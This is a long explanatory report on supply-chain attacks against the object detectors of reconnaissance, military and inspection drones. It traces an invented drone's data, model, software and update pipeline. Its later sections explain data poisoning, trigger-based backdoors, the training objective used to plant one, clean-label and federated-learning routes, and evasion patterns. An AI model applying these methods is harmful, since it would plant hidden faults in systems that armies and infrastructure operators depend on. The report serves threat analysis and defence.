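# Supply-chain attacks on the vision models of drones and autonomous systems in defence and critical infrastructure

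## What does a vision-based drone depend on, and where can its suppliers be attacked?

A supply-chain attack reaches its target through something a supplier provides. Drone makers get many components from suppliers, and in recent years these have come to include perception models, which are trained to turn camera or other sensor data into a description of the scene, such as which objects are present and where. Armies use drones with these models for reconnaissance, police and border forces use them to follow people, and pipeline and power-line operators use them for inspection. Few makers build the model from scratch. They start with photographs that other people collected and a model that other people trained, and they run the result on other companies' chips and software. Someone who tampers with any of these may change what the drone reports without going near it.

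The Plover is an invented example of an ordinary reconnaissance drone, small and with four rotors. Its maker, also invented, sells it to an army and to a pipeline company. The drone flies along a road, finds vehicles and sends the operator video with boxes drawn around them. On command, it follows one of the vehicles. *Project SCOUT* (Yousuf, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a real interceptor drone from Drexel University in enough detail to check most of the Plover's parts against it.

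### One image, from lens to motor

The Plover's camera sends about thirty frames a second to a companion computer, a small Linux machine beside the flight controller. PX4, an open-source autopilot project, describes this as a typical layout, in which the flight controller keeps the aircraft in the air, the companion computer handles the vision, and a fast data link connects the two.

On the companion computer, each frame goes into an object detector, a perception model that draws boxes around objects and labels them. The Plover's detector belongs to the YOLO family ("You Only Look Once"), compact models that are common on drones because they run quickly on small chips. For every frame it outputs a list of boxes, each with a position, a size, a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. On SCOUT this step takes 7.9 of the roughly 21 milliseconds needed for the whole perception chain. The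 detector is the learned part. It recognises a truck from above using its weights, the numbers it learned in training, rather than rules written by a programmer.

Detections can appear and disappear from one frame to the next, so a tracker links them over time. *A Heterogeneous UAV UGV Methodology for Aerial Tracking of Mini Autonomous Cars* (2026) notes that systems of this sort often join the detector to a Kalman filter, a fixed mathematical method that predicts an object's next position from its past motion, then corrects the prediction with each new measurement. SCOUT's tracker matches confident detections to existing tracks first and keeps weak ones, down to a confidence of 0.06, in case the target has only blurred. A further filter discards a box if its centre has jumped by more than twice the diagonal of the last accepted box and its confidence does not exceed the highest of the last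 ten frames. In a test over 1,827 frames, this filter removed all 30 false detections and one true one.

That is a good result against noise, but the filter uses the detector's own confidence as evidence, so it is a much weaker check on a detector that is confidently wrong. Conventional code like this can smooth a detector's output but cannot restore a truck that the detector never reported. SCOUT drops the target after half a second without a valid detection.

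Some trackers are themselves learned models. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) studies drones that follow a chosen person, whose trackers usually rely on a neural network that takes a reference picture of the target and searches for it in each new frame. A maker who picks this design has two models to secure, compared with one in the Plover.

Next, guidance code turns the box into motion. SCOUT measures how far the centre of the box lies from the centre of the picture, $e$, and how fast that gap is changing, $\dot e$, and commands a sideways speed of

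$$v = -\,\mathrm{clip}(k_p\, e + k_d\, \dot e,\; v_{\max})$$

where $k_p$ and $k_d$ are constants that an engineer sets and "clip" caps the speed, at 1.6 metres per second in the trials. A drone that follows its target also has to keep its distance, and Xie and colleagues found that most do so by holding the box at a constant size: if the box shrinks, the drone moves forward.

The flight controller converts the speed command into motor commands, also using conventional code. PX4's *Controller Diagrams* shows a chain of standard feedback formulas. *Copter Attitude Control*, from the rival open-source autopilot ArduPilot, describes the same approach for each axis, with one formula converting the error in angle into a desired rotation rate and another converting the error in rotation rate into a motor command. On common hardware, this loop repeats 400 times a second.

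The last dependency is the human operator, if there is one. Flight controllers accept commands from a companion computer only in a particular mode, and PX4's *Offboard Control* explains how an operator can use the radio handset to leave that mode and retake control. This helps if the Plover flies somewhere strange, but it helps less if the Plover flies perfectly and a box is missing from the video, because nothing then prompts the operator to intervene. An operator who studies the raw picture may well spot the truck anyway, but one who has several feeds open and relies on the boxes probably won't.

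### Where the model came from

The Plover's one learned part has a longer history than the aircraft, starting with the images used to train it. The company has only a few thousand aerial photographs of its own, which is too few, so it adds public collections. The SCOUT team did much the same. They trained on four existing datasets totalling 184,400 images, then on 3,494 pictures they had taken of their target drone, and held back another 437 to check the result. The largest of the four datasets was partly their own earlier work, but about 82,000 images came from other groups.

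A person then draws a box around every vehicle in each training image and labels it, and the model learns to reproduce those boxes and labels. This work is tedious, so developers prefer to outsource it or at least use someone else's tools. *Vision-Based Leader-Follower Formation Control for Cooperative UAVs in GPS-Degraded Environments* (2026) used a tool from the company Roboflow to label some 1,339 images, a mixture of public photographs and computer renderings. The Plover's maker sends its photographs to a labelling contractor.

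The Plover's maker downloads a pretrained model, one that somebody else has already trained, and trains it further. Ultralytics, the company that publishes the current YOLO models, writes that detection models "are almost always trained by transfer", meaning from existing weights. According to its *YOLO26 Training Recipe*, Ultralytics trained each standard YOLO26 model first on an image collection called Objects365 and then on the better-known COCO collection. The Plover's detector therefore depends on two sets of photographs that nobody at the Plover's maker has looked at.

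In this case the published file lists its starting weights, but that record is only as trustworthy as the file, and many models come with less information. Developers often download them from a model hub, a public website where anyone can get models and datasets. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that the biggest hub, Hugging Face, holds more than two million models. It also cites research on language models that found their dependencies "often implicit and poorly tracked".

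The company next fine-tunes the pretrained model by training it further on its own data. This takes few images because, as Ultralytics' *How to Fine-Tune YOLO on a Custom Dataset* explains, the pretrained weights already respond to edges, textures and shapes, so the model only has to learn the new classes. For SCOUT, ten passes over the new images raised the detector's score on a standard accuracy measure from 0.878 to 0.955, where 1 is perfect. But fine-tuning adjusts the supplier's weights rather than replacing them, so the company's model starts with whatever they contain.

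The trained model still has to be adapted to the aircraft's computer. SCOUT exported its model to an exchange format and then ran it through TensorRT, Nvidia's compiler for its own chips, which merged layers of the network and cut the precision of the arithmetic to 16 bits. This raised the speed of the perception chain from 22.5 to 48 frames a second. The result is a binary file that suits one type of chip. Because this file differs from the original model, a digital fingerprint of the original weights will not match it, and unless the maker repeats its tests after conversion, the converted file is untested.

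Finally, the company installs the file on each Plover. Every few months it retrains the detector and sends a new version from an update server. On systems like this, the companion computer that runs the detector usually also handles the links to ground stations and the cloud. PX4 supplies no software for mobile-network or cloud connections, so these require custom development. The update path is therefore likely to be one of the least standardised parts of the aircraft.

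### Six parts, six ways in

Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and agencies in seven other countries divides the AI supply chain into training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. These categories fit the Plover well enough. Each of the six rows below gives one hypothetical compromise.

| Part | On the Plover | One possible compromise |
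|---|---|---|
| Training data | Public image collections and the company's own photographs | A contributor to a public collection adds wrongly labelled pictures of one vehicle type, and the detector learns to overlook it |
| Model | Pretrained weights from a hub | Someone publishes weights with a hidden fault under a name that looks official |
| Software | Training framework, converter and the libraries they need | A library contains malicious code that alters the weights during conversion |
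| Infrastructure | The company's training and update servers | An intruder swaps the tested model for another just before the aircraft download it |
| Hardware | The onboard AI chip with its firmware and drivers | A doctored driver gives an outsider control of the companion computer |
| Third-party services | The labelling contractor and the cloud host | An attacker takes over a contractor's account and changes labels |

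Some of the risks in the table are newer than others. The Australian Cyber Security Centre considers most infrastructure and hardware risks much the same as in any computer system, apart from the extra drivers and firmware that AI chips bring. A security team with no knowledge of neural networks could handle a good part of the table. The rows also overlap. For example, a corrupt label is a fault in the data regardless of whose account it came through.

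One can also sort the same risks by when the attacker intervenes. In *Machine learning models have a supply chain problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues mark eight points of attack between producer and user, including an unauthorised change to the source material, a compromised dependency, a compromised training process, the upload of a modified model and the takeover of the hub itself. Their diagram is nearly identical to the one they show for ordinary open-source software, with "train" in place of "build". They complain that researchers have studied poisoned training data at length and the other entry points far less. This matters to the Plover's maker because careful inspection of the photographs does not protect against an intruder on the update server.

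### Poisoning, backdoors, and attacks that need no supplier

Data poisoning means altering training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes it from model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the model or its parameters directly. Either can be crude. For example, if an attacker scrambles a fifth of the labels, the Plover will miss trucks everywhere, and its maker will probably notice in the first round of tests.

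A backdoor, or trojan, is harder to notice because it is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. NIST gives the example of a small square of white pixels that, anywhere in a picture, makes the model give the label the attacker picked. A backdoored Plover might find trucks as reliably as any competitor's drone but miss those that carry a certain mark. According to the NIST glossary, the trigger has to be rare in normal operation, or users will become suspicious.

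Poisoning and backdoors are different, though people sometimes use the terms interchangeably. Poisoned data is one way to plant a backdoor, but an attacker with access to the weights or the training code can plant one without altering any training images, and many poisoning attacks involve no trigger. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control over both the training data and the data the model processes in use. To attack the Plover this way, someone must first get into the supply chain, perhaps years ahead, and someone must later put the trigger in front of the camera.

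An evasion attack fools an untampered model by changing what its camera captures. Xie and colleagues printed a pattern on an umbrella and had the person the drone was following open it. The pattern made the tracker draw its box too small, the guidance code treated the smaller box as a target moving away, and the drone flew close enough to catch with a net or to crash. This worked every time in closed-loop flights against a drone they had built, whose tracking model they knew in full, and it also worked on three unmodified commercial drones from DJI and HoverAir. To an observer on the ground, evasion and a triggered backdoor could look alike, since both involve an odd pattern and a wrong output. Installing a clean copy of the weights removes a backdoor but leaves the model just as vulnerable to evasion.

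Jamming and satellite-navigation spoofing are a separate category of attack. A jammer overwhelms a radio link with noise, so the Plover loses its video feed or its operator's commands. A spoofer transmits counterfeit satellite signals, so the receiver calculates the wrong position. Neither changes the model, and the interference stops when the transmitter does, while a backdoor stays in every copy of the model file until someone replaces that copy. However, Yousuf and colleagues present onboard vision as a jamming-resistant way to intercept drones, because the aircraft needs no ground station to find its target, and a drone that flies without a link depends more on its detector.

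### Why a tampered model is not like tampered code

Suppose someone alters the Plover's guidance code so that it ignores every target in the left half of the picture. The formula for the sideways speed has only two constants and a cap, so an engineer who reads the altered version will see an extra condition, and a comparison with last month's version will show which line changed. Reviewers do miss code that attackers have hidden, but the change is there to be found, and a person who finds it can understand what it does.

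Reading a detector's weights doesn't show how it will behave. Ultralytics' *Choose a Model Size* lists 2.4 million parameters for the smallest YOLO26 detector and 55.7 million for the largest. Reading the smallest detector's parameters at one per second, without a break, would take about four weeks. No single weight stands for "truck" or for "ignore this one", because the detector's behaviour comes from all the weights acting together on a particular image. Comparing the weights with an earlier version doesn't help much either, because legitimate fine-tuning also changes weights throughout the network, and the reason for a change can't be read from the weights.

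Some attacks on model files are ordinary malware. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes packages in which an attacker has hidden code that runs as soon as a user loads the model. Safer file formats that hold only numbers prevent most of these attacks, but they don't stop backdoors, because a backdoor also consists only of numbers.

The Atlantic Council's *Securing data in the AI supply chain* makes a similar distinction. It concludes that the familiar safeguards of access control, monitoring and encryption would mitigate many of the risks to AI data, but it singles out poisoned training data and backdoors in neural networks as risks they do not cover adequately. A checksum or digital signature, the most basic safeguard, has the same limit. The Plover's maker can use it to confirm that the weights it downloaded are the ones the supplier published, but not whether they were already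 compromised when published.

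## Why are defence contractors and infrastructure operators particularly exposed?

A signature only identifies a file's supplier, so the Plover's maker has to trust whoever trained the weights, and the army and the pipeline company have to trust the Plover's maker. Many industries depend on their suppliers in this way, but defence contractors and infrastructure operators are particularly exposed because foreign governments have reasons to sabotage them, and because their models matter most in situations that ordinary testing rarely includes. This dependence on suppliers is easiest to document in defence, largely because of the war in Ukraine.

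### Borrowed vision on military drones

Ukraine's forces strike targets with more than 70 different systems that use AI and computer vision, and over 200 Ukrainian companies make AI-enabled drones, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*. These 2026 figures cover navigation and final-approach guidance as well as object recognition, so they don't measure how many drones carry a publicly available object detector. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, found that Ukrainian engineers increasingly start from open-source vision frameworks and existing models.

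One example is ZIR, a module about the size of a bar of soap that adds target detection to almost any strike drone. It combines a small computer, a camera and a model that its maker pretrained on open-source data. The model recognises tanks, artillery and infantry, as well as civilian cars and minivans. Another is Vector, a reconnaissance drone from Quantum Systems, which has more than 500 systems in Ukraine. Vector processes its images on a Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer that Nvidia designed for robots and machine vision.

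NATO countries use similar components. In early 2026, the Swedish start-up Scaleout flew a drone that identified targets without outside help. It ran YOLOv8 Nano, a very small public detector, on a Jetson board that hobbyists can buy (Tom's Hardware, *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*). Scaleout's specification also lists TensorRT, the Nvidia compiler that the SCOUT team used. The start-up labels its images with the free version of Label Studio (Ultralytics, 2026). A related demonstration used an explosive drone from the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors, but NATO had not placed an order when Tom's Hardware published its article.

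The detector also depends on other people's code. Just Security's *Hiding in Plain Sight* describes how an image in a surveillance drone may pass first through OpenCV, a free image-processing library, and then into a machine-learning framework that relies on hundreds of other packages written by people around the world. Flight and radio software is often free too. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' *How software modifications affects drone warfare*, the overwhelming majority of drones on both sides in Ukraine use open-source programs such as Betaflight, which configures the flight controller. Root Nation's *How 19-Year-Old Ukrainian Is Developing Computer Vision System for FPV Drones* describes a developer who labelled his own pictures for two weeks, then gave himself 48 hours to train two target detectors with OpenCV and YOLO. A prototype like this is far from a weapon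 in service, but no one could have built it on that schedule without existing software.

Russia's drones also depend on foreign commercial parts. *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (Khrystoforov, 2025) reports that Ukrainian specialists found a Jetson Orin in a new version of the Shahed attack drone. They had earlier found one in the V2U, a Russian drone that can search for targets by itself. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* examines 705 AI-relevant parts from Russian unmanned systems and traces more than half to companies headquartered in the United States. Most were ordinary commercial electronics.

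Skydio, an American company that has shipped about 1,000 drones to Ukraine, is one exception. Its own engineers refine its detection models, which grew out of a tracker for filming athletes. The use of AI on drones was also limited until recently. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about half a per cent of the nearly two million drones its industry built that year. The ministry now wants computer vision on every drone at the front.

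### Scarce pictures, short deadlines and little money

Photographs of enemy vehicles are hard to get before a war and go out of date during one. CSIS describes how a group of Ukrainian volunteers, who later became the defence ministry's Avengers team, began in 2022 by labelling footage from cameras beside main roads and training models to recognise Russian equipment on the move. The footage lost much of its value when Russian forces withdrew from the north and their columns disappeared from the roads. The team then had to work with drone video, in which the same tank might be a few pixels wide and seen from any angle. A pretrained model is very attractive to a small company in that position because it needs only a modest number of new pictures.

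Training a model from scratch would also cost more than many of these companies can afford. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) puts investment in Ukrainian defence technology companies at about $129 million for 2025. Split evenly among the 200 or so makers of AI drones, that would be less than $650,000 each, and they shared it with many other kinds of business. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a guidance module with a camera and a computer that costs around $50 to $100. CSIS notes that low cost often outweighs the benefits of a custom design on an expendable drone. At such low prices, a maker would probably struggle to fund an audit of someone else's training data.

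Makers retrain detectors often and on short deadlines because the enemy's new decoys and camouflage can spoil a detector's results. Scaleout's system is an extreme case. A ground station beside the drones selects useful frames, an operator untrained in machine learning labels them, and the station fine-tunes the detector on site. Ultralytics, which supplies the model and so has an interest in the story, reports that this cuts an update from weeks to hours. But each update produces a new model, so a week-long test programme can't keep up if the model changes every day.

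Scaleout also merges the updates from different sites into one shared model, a method called federated learning. Each site sends only its updated weights, about 10 megabytes at a time, while the footage stays where the drones recorded it. This protects secret images and suits a poor radio link. But the people who run the central server can't see the images behind an update. If someone at one site deliberately mislabels images, the other sites may receive part of the result with little to warn them.

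### What a buyer can see

If the army buys the Plover as part of a border-surveillance system from a large arms company (the prime contractor), the Plover's maker is a first-tier supplier. The firm that labels its photographs is on the second tier, and the freelancers who draw the boxes are on the third. Flack writes in *Blind spot* that defence organisations may know their first tier fairly well but often know much less about the next two, which include many smaller technology firms and software dependencies.

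A free download may not belong to any supplier tier, because no one signs a contract for it. Ultralytics sells a licence to companies that want to use its models in closed-source products, so an army could at least ask the Plover's maker for that document. But the people who took and labelled the photographs in the COCO dataset have no relationship with the Plover's maker. RUSI's *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a guest commentary for the British defence think tank, observes that organisations buying an AI product get little or no information about its datasets and weights, and may lack the contractual power to demand more. Any supplier they ask can reasonably reply that it is only one of many.

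Companies' public filings seldom identify who controls the open-source components they use, or which country's laws those people work under, according to Just Security. It notes that Palantir, an American defence software company, does warn investors about weaknesses in such components. Just Security gives the example of easyjson, a popular programming library that drew scrutiny in 2025 because engineers at VK, a Russian technology company, had developed it. Nobody identified anything malicious in the code, but many users had apparently never checked who owned the library, even though the account that hosted it was public.

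Suppliers can know just as little about where their products end up. The Insider reports that Nvidia, when shown photographs of a Jetson Orin from a Russian drone, confirmed what it was but said it can't track each device once resellers have it. General Dan Caine, the most senior US military officer, has expressed concern about the Pentagon's growing reliance on private software not originally designed for military use, according to Security Boulevard's *Pentagon Grapples With Securing AI as It Moves Toward Autonomous Warfare*.

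Attackers pursue the whole defence sector, down to start-ups with niche products, says Luke McNamara, a threat analyst at Google, in Help Net Security's *The defense industrial base is a prime target for cyber disruption*. They especially target companies whose parts have both civilian and military uses, such as drone components. McNamara says the biggest mistaken assumption he still sees among contractors is that attackers will overlook small firms. Much of what he describes is ransomware and extortion rather than tampering with a detector, but an intruder who gets in for one purpose can reach the same servers for another. A small supplier may also give an attacker more reach than a large one. Dozens of manufacturers fit The Fourth Law's module to their drones, so a tampered version would spread to all of them.

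Small suppliers also have less to spend on security. JR Williamson, security chief of the contractor Leidos, has warned that they can't afford to defend themselves continuously with the most capable AI models, while state-backed attackers use the same models against them. The Internet Security Alliance's *AI and Cybersecurity in the Defense Industrial Base* (2026), which is based on his presentation, also asks the US government to help pay for this defence, so he isn't a neutral source on this point.

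### Outsourced labels and shared battlefield footage

Pooling has made military photographs less scarce than they were in 2022. The Avengers team's collection now holds five million labelled battlefield frames, and the ministry lets Ukrainian defence companies train on it. More than 100 companies use the Brave1 Dataroom, a separate platform for intercepting aerial targets. Firms in partner countries can also apply for the Avengers data, as Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames* reports. In the United States, a start-up called Enabled Intelligence offers contractors more than 500,000 hours of labelled combat drone video, according to UNITED24 Media's *500,000 Hours of Ukraine Combat Footage Are Now Training the Next Generation*.

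Pooling data has security advantages. The ministry wrote labelling standards that a start-up would be unlikely to produce on its own. It also keeps a separate set of test images, including tanks under camouflage or anti-drone nets, which makes for a harder test than most small makers could set. But any fault in a shared collection reaches everyone who trains on it. The ministry didn't have enough staff to label the footage, so volunteers and private companies helped. Vetted developers train on selected portions of the data inside a protected environment, which keeps the images from leaking but probably also limits how thoroughly developers can inspect them. Euromaidan Press describes the screening of companies as a guard against leaks to the enemy. Corrupting labels is a different threat, because it requires permission to change the data rather than to copy it.

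Companies that don't use the pooled data are exposed to a simpler attack. CSIS lists social media among their sources of training images, and the enemy can post images there.

A system's ordinary errors can also hide errors planted by an attacker. The Avengers system finds about 70 per cent of the enemy equipment in the video it analyses. That is useful across more than 100,000 video streams a month, but the system still misses about 30 per cent of the equipment in normal operation. If it missed one more item because an attacker had tampered with it, an analyst would have no particular reason to suspect sabotage.

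### Pipelines, substations and railways

Inspection drones photograph power lines and pipelines, and a model flags possible problems such as a cracked insulator, a tree too close to a cable, or an excavator digging beside a buried pipe. Fixed cameras watch substation fences, quays and railway crossings, with models that detect people and vehicles. Evidence of which models these systems run comes mainly from the companies that sell them, because no enemy is shooting them down and publishing photographs of their electronics, as happens with military drones. Ultralytics markets YOLO models for aerial imagery and perimeter monitoring. It also presents energy sites and remote facilities as a further use for the Scaleout platform, which retrains models for reconnaissance drones. This is marketing material and gives no customer numbers, but it suggests that a pipeline company and an army can easily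 end up using the same 10-megabyte model.

The operator rarely chooses the detector. It hires an integrator to assemble cameras, recorders, software and alarms into one system, and the integrator may buy cameras with a detector already built in. To find out which photographs trained that detector, the operator has to ask the integrator, who has to ask the camera maker. The camera maker may have downloaded the weights from a model hub, and the original developer may no longer be available to answer.

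Long service lives increase the exposure. Flack points out that a military platform may serve for 20 or 30 years while the digital technology inside it changes several times. Substations and pipelines also last for decades, and their operators tend not to change working equipment because every change risks an outage. A camera from 2026 could still be running its first detector in the mid-2030s. An attacker would then have years to exploit a hidden fault, and the supplier could go out of business in that time.

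Many of these sites have no permanent staff and use cameras in place of guards, so nobody is there to notice if the vision model misses an intruder. Sending a technician is expensive, which makes remote updates attractive, but these give attackers another route to the model. The operator's staff know about electrical transformers or signalling rather than machine learning, so if a detector began to miss one type of van, they would probably suspect a dirty lens before they suspected tampering.

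The consequences of a missed detection depend on how the operator uses the detector's output. When the Plover flies for the pipeline company, it flags excavators along the route, and a dispatcher sends a patrol to each one. If the detector misses an excavator, no patrol goes out and the digging continues, with no record that anyone made a decision. A miss in a power-line survey is easier to correct, because the pictures go into an archive, an engineer may look at them again, and another flight will cover the same line next season. The detector's output has the most direct effect in systems that act without human approval, such as a level-crossing camera that keeps the signal red while it detects a car on the track. If the camera misses the car, the signal turns green within seconds unless another sensor detects it.

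### Patient attackers, identical copies and rare moments

Both groups face adversaries who can wait. McNamara believes that campaigns against defence companies often aim to gain access for use in a future war. A hidden fault in a model suits that kind of planning because it does no noticeable harm in the meantime, though it would be of little use to a criminal who needs a ransom quickly.

Both also run many copies of one model. Suppose a detector misses one truck in ten, and three Plovers fly over the same truck. If their misses were independent, the chance of all three missing it would be $0.1^3$, or one in a thousand. The real chance is higher even without tampering, because the three drones run the same weights and see much the same scene. If the weights contain a reliable backdoor and its trigger is on the truck, all three will miss it. The same risk applies to forty substations that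 use one make of camera.

Testing often misses rare events. If a decisive situation comes up once in every 1,000 flights, a programme of 200 flights has an 82 per cent chance of never encountering it, since $0.999^{200} \approx 0.82$. Armies and infrastructure operators face many such situations. A remote substation may go for years without a serious intruder, and a border drone may see only farm traffic until an invasion begins. A backdoor trigger is even harder to catch in testing because the attacker decides when it appears and can make sure it never does during a test.

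### Where the two groups differ

Secrecy both helps and hinders the military in defending against these attacks. According to CSIS, Ukrainian makers encrypt the software on their drones so that a captured one reveals little. The encryption also keeps some useful information from an attacker planning to compromise the drones. Russian makers have at times been less careful: researchers found unencrypted data on a Jetson module, and The Insider reports that it included code showing which categories of object the system had learned to attack. But secrecy also prevents a contractor from giving its model to an outside laboratory or warning competitors about a bad dataset. An electricity company can do both more easily, although an attacker may be able to learn from its public tenders exactly which cameras it buys.

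In Ukraine, a human operator still makes the final decision to attack, according to the defence ministry, and KSE Institute also describes military AI there as mainly under human control. An operator is more likely to catch the error when a detector labels a bus as a tank than when it fails to report a tank. Once the operator has confirmed a target and the drone has locked on, the drone can also continue after jamming has cut the link, and then nobody can correct it. Some systems may have no operator even at the start. CSIS judges that Russia has likely used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. In infrastructure, a person normally reads the inspection report before anyone sends a repair crew, but a guard watching many screens mostly looks at the one sounding an alarm and may miss an intruder the model doesn't detect.

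Some parts of civilian infrastructure have stricter safety rules than defence. A railway generally has to show that a new signalling component fails safely before trains depend on it, and its engineers will ask what happens if a camera is wrong, whatever the reason. Fence cameras don't get the same scrutiny, because their failure isn't a safety matter in the same sense.

The two sectors differ most in the consequences of a false alarm. A weapon that classifies a minivan as a tank can kill a family. At a substation, a false alarm sends a guard on a wasted drive, but after twenty such drives the operator will turn the sensitivity down or stop sending anyone, and a real intruder will then be missed or ignored. An attacker could therefore gain from a fault that produces too many detections at an infrastructure site, while a military buyer would quickly ground a drone with the same fault.

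### What reduces the exposure

Military and industrial networks are often isolated from the internet, which makes it much harder for an intruder to swap a model on an update server. Isolation helps less against a model that is already compromised when it arrives, because an authorised employee usually carries the weights into the network. In *Examining Supply Chain Risks in Autonomous Weapon Systems and Artificial Intelligence*, Wyatt (2023) draws on earlier research to argue that isolated AI systems resist hacking better but remain open to poisoned data. Isolation also doesn't block a backdoor's trigger, which comes through the camera.

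Acceptance tests, which a buyer runs before paying for a product, catch many faults. For example, routine checks reportedly found that cameras for a Royal Navy boat were contacting an address in China. Tests would probably also catch a crudely poisoned detector. They would miss a carefully made backdoor, which sends no traffic for a network monitor to detect. Demanding tests still exclude the many attackers who can't make a backdoor that carefully.

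Constant retraining is a burden in other respects, but it may thwart an attacker who planted a fault years ago, because the maker may have switched to another model since then. The benefit depends on whether makers replace the base model or only build on it. Ultralytics recommends YOLO26 for new projects, yet Scaleout's most-used model in June 2026 was still YOLOv8 nano, from 2023.

The defence industry also has long experience with AI, over forty years by Williamson's count. He ranked eight AI risks for the sector, placing data poisoning and other manipulation fifth and dependence on third parties sixth. He rated both as high, but below three that he called critical: AI agents with access to tools, unreliable outputs that people trust too much, and leaks of secret data. The ranking covers all uses of AI in defence companies, including office software, so it is a poor guide to drones. It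 does suggest that a security chief with a limited budget would spend it on other AI risks first.

### Are carmakers and hospitals any safer?

Carmakers buy from some of the same suppliers. SOFF, the Swedish defence industry association, lists BMW and Scania among Scaleout's customers and partners, alongside Saab and BAE Systems Bofors. A perception model used in a popular car can run on far more vehicles than any army has drones, and many cars now receive updates over the air. Carmakers have also seen how dependent they are on suppliers. RUSI recalls the disruption in November 2025, when export controls held up chips made in China by Nexperia, although that was a shortage rather than sabotage. Large carmakers have the advantage of money and data. They can film their own roads, employ dedicated perception teams and draw on a vast amount of ordinary driving. Accidental faults show up sooner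 or later in that much driving, but none of these resources would reveal a fault that appears only when triggered.

Like pipeline companies, hospitals buy imaging software through vendors, keep equipment for many years and seldom employ people who could examine a model. Privacy law makes medical images scarce, which pushes developers towards shared collections and pretrained weights. But a radiologist usually looks at the scan as well as the software's marks on it, and regulators review many diagnostic products before sale. A drone operator with six video feeds has neither the time nor the training to check each one independently of the software.

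Defence contractors and infrastructure operators are particularly exposed mostly because an attacker has more to gain, not because their supply chains are unusually bad. A hospital may know less about its models than an arms company does, but a foreign government would gain little from one misread X-ray. If a drone's vision model failed to detect one convoy at the right moment, that could justify years of preparation. On this reasoning, the most exposed systems are armed drones that finish their missions without a radio link, while an inspection drone whose pictures an engineer checks anyway is no more exposed than a hospital scanner.

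## How can an object detector be made to carry a hidden fault?

An attacker can use ordinary training to make a detector miss certain trucks. Training adjusts the detector's weights step by step to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far its output is from the boxes and labels that people supplied as the correct answer. The loss is high when the detector misses a truck, misplaces its box or labels it a bus. To plant a backdoor, the attacker keeps this procedure and adds pictures for which the supplied answer is false.

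### One set of weights for two jobs

The attacker looks for the weights $\theta$ that make the following sum as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)\;+\;\lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell\big(f_\theta(x'_j),\,y^*_j\big)$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the detector's output for a picture $x$, and $\ell$ is the loss. The first term is the average loss over $N$ clean pictures $x_i$ with their correct boxes $y_i$. Honest training uses only this term, which makes the model good enough for someone to want it. The second term is the average loss over $M$ pictures $x'_j$ that contain the trigger, measured against the output $y^*_j$ that the attacker wants. For the Plover, that output might be the correct boxes for everything except the marked truck. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts, and at $\lambda = 0$ the result is an honest model.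 *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two sums without a separate weight, so the number of triggered pictures sets how much the second sum counts.

Accuracy on clean pictures hardly changes because the two terms concern different pictures and seldom conflict. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which introduced this kind of attack, illustrates this with two hypothetical networks running side by side, one that recognises objects normally and one that only detects the trigger. A small final stage overrides the first network's answer when the trigger is present. On clean pictures, this combination would be exactly as accurate as the first network alone. A buyer who had specified the network's layout would notice the extra parts, so the paper examined whether a single network with the specified layout could do both jobs.

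Training can in effect build a second network, which detects a hidden trigger, inside the one that does the normal task. In a model that read handwritten digits, the attack raised errors on clean images by at most 0.17 percentage points, and its simplest version failed on no more than 0.09 per cent of triggered images. In a later experiment with traffic signs, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons near the end of the network's image-processing layers that were active only when the trigger was in the picture.

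A backdoored model can still label clean objects correctly only if it can learn to recognise the trigger. When Liu and colleagues used a very faint trigger, the share of clean objects that the model labelled correctly fell from above 90 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, so it would fail the first acceptance test. They attribute the drop to the model linking many everyday patterns with the attacker's chosen label because it couldn't pick out the trigger.

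### What each attacker can reach

Only someone who runs the training can choose $\lambda$ or change the loss. A contributor to a public photo collection or a freelancer at the Plover's labelling contractor can't do either, but they can supply pictures that contain a trigger and false boxes. The Plover's maker then minimises the loss over all its pictures, including the attacker's, and so unknowingly carries out the second half of the objective. The share of pictures the attacker has altered takes the place of $\lambda$. This attacker usually can't see the finished model or check that the backdoor works, and anyone who looks closely at an altered picture may notice the missing box.

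Some attacks plant a hidden fault without using false labels. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys these "clean-label" attacks, in which each altered image keeps a plausible label and the fault comes only from the changes to the image. A second person checking the labels would find nothing to correct.

A provider that trains a model and publishes the weights has far more freedom because it controls the data, the loss and the number of attempts. It can measure both terms of the objective before release, and it can edit the weights after training. Abbasi and colleagues point out that such edits may leave no clear sign in the training data. They also describe research in which a backdoor in a pretrained model passed to the models that others built on it.

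Federated learning, which Scaleout uses, gives each participant some of a provider's power over the model. According to the same survey, a single malicious participant can insert a backdoor into the shared model by sending carefully chosen updates, often more effectively than by poisoning data. A compromised ground station might therefore do more harm than a dishonest labeller.

An insider could be in any of these positions. Someone at the labelling contractor could make the same changes as a labeller, and an engineer with access to the Plover's training server could make the same changes as a provider. In the threat model of Gu and colleagues, the attacker never sees the private pictures the buyer uses to test the model, but an engineer at the buyer's own company may have chosen them. That engineer could also replace the finished model file without touching the training. Insiders risk being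 identified, because few people have such access and server logs may show who used it.

### Buying a share of a dataset

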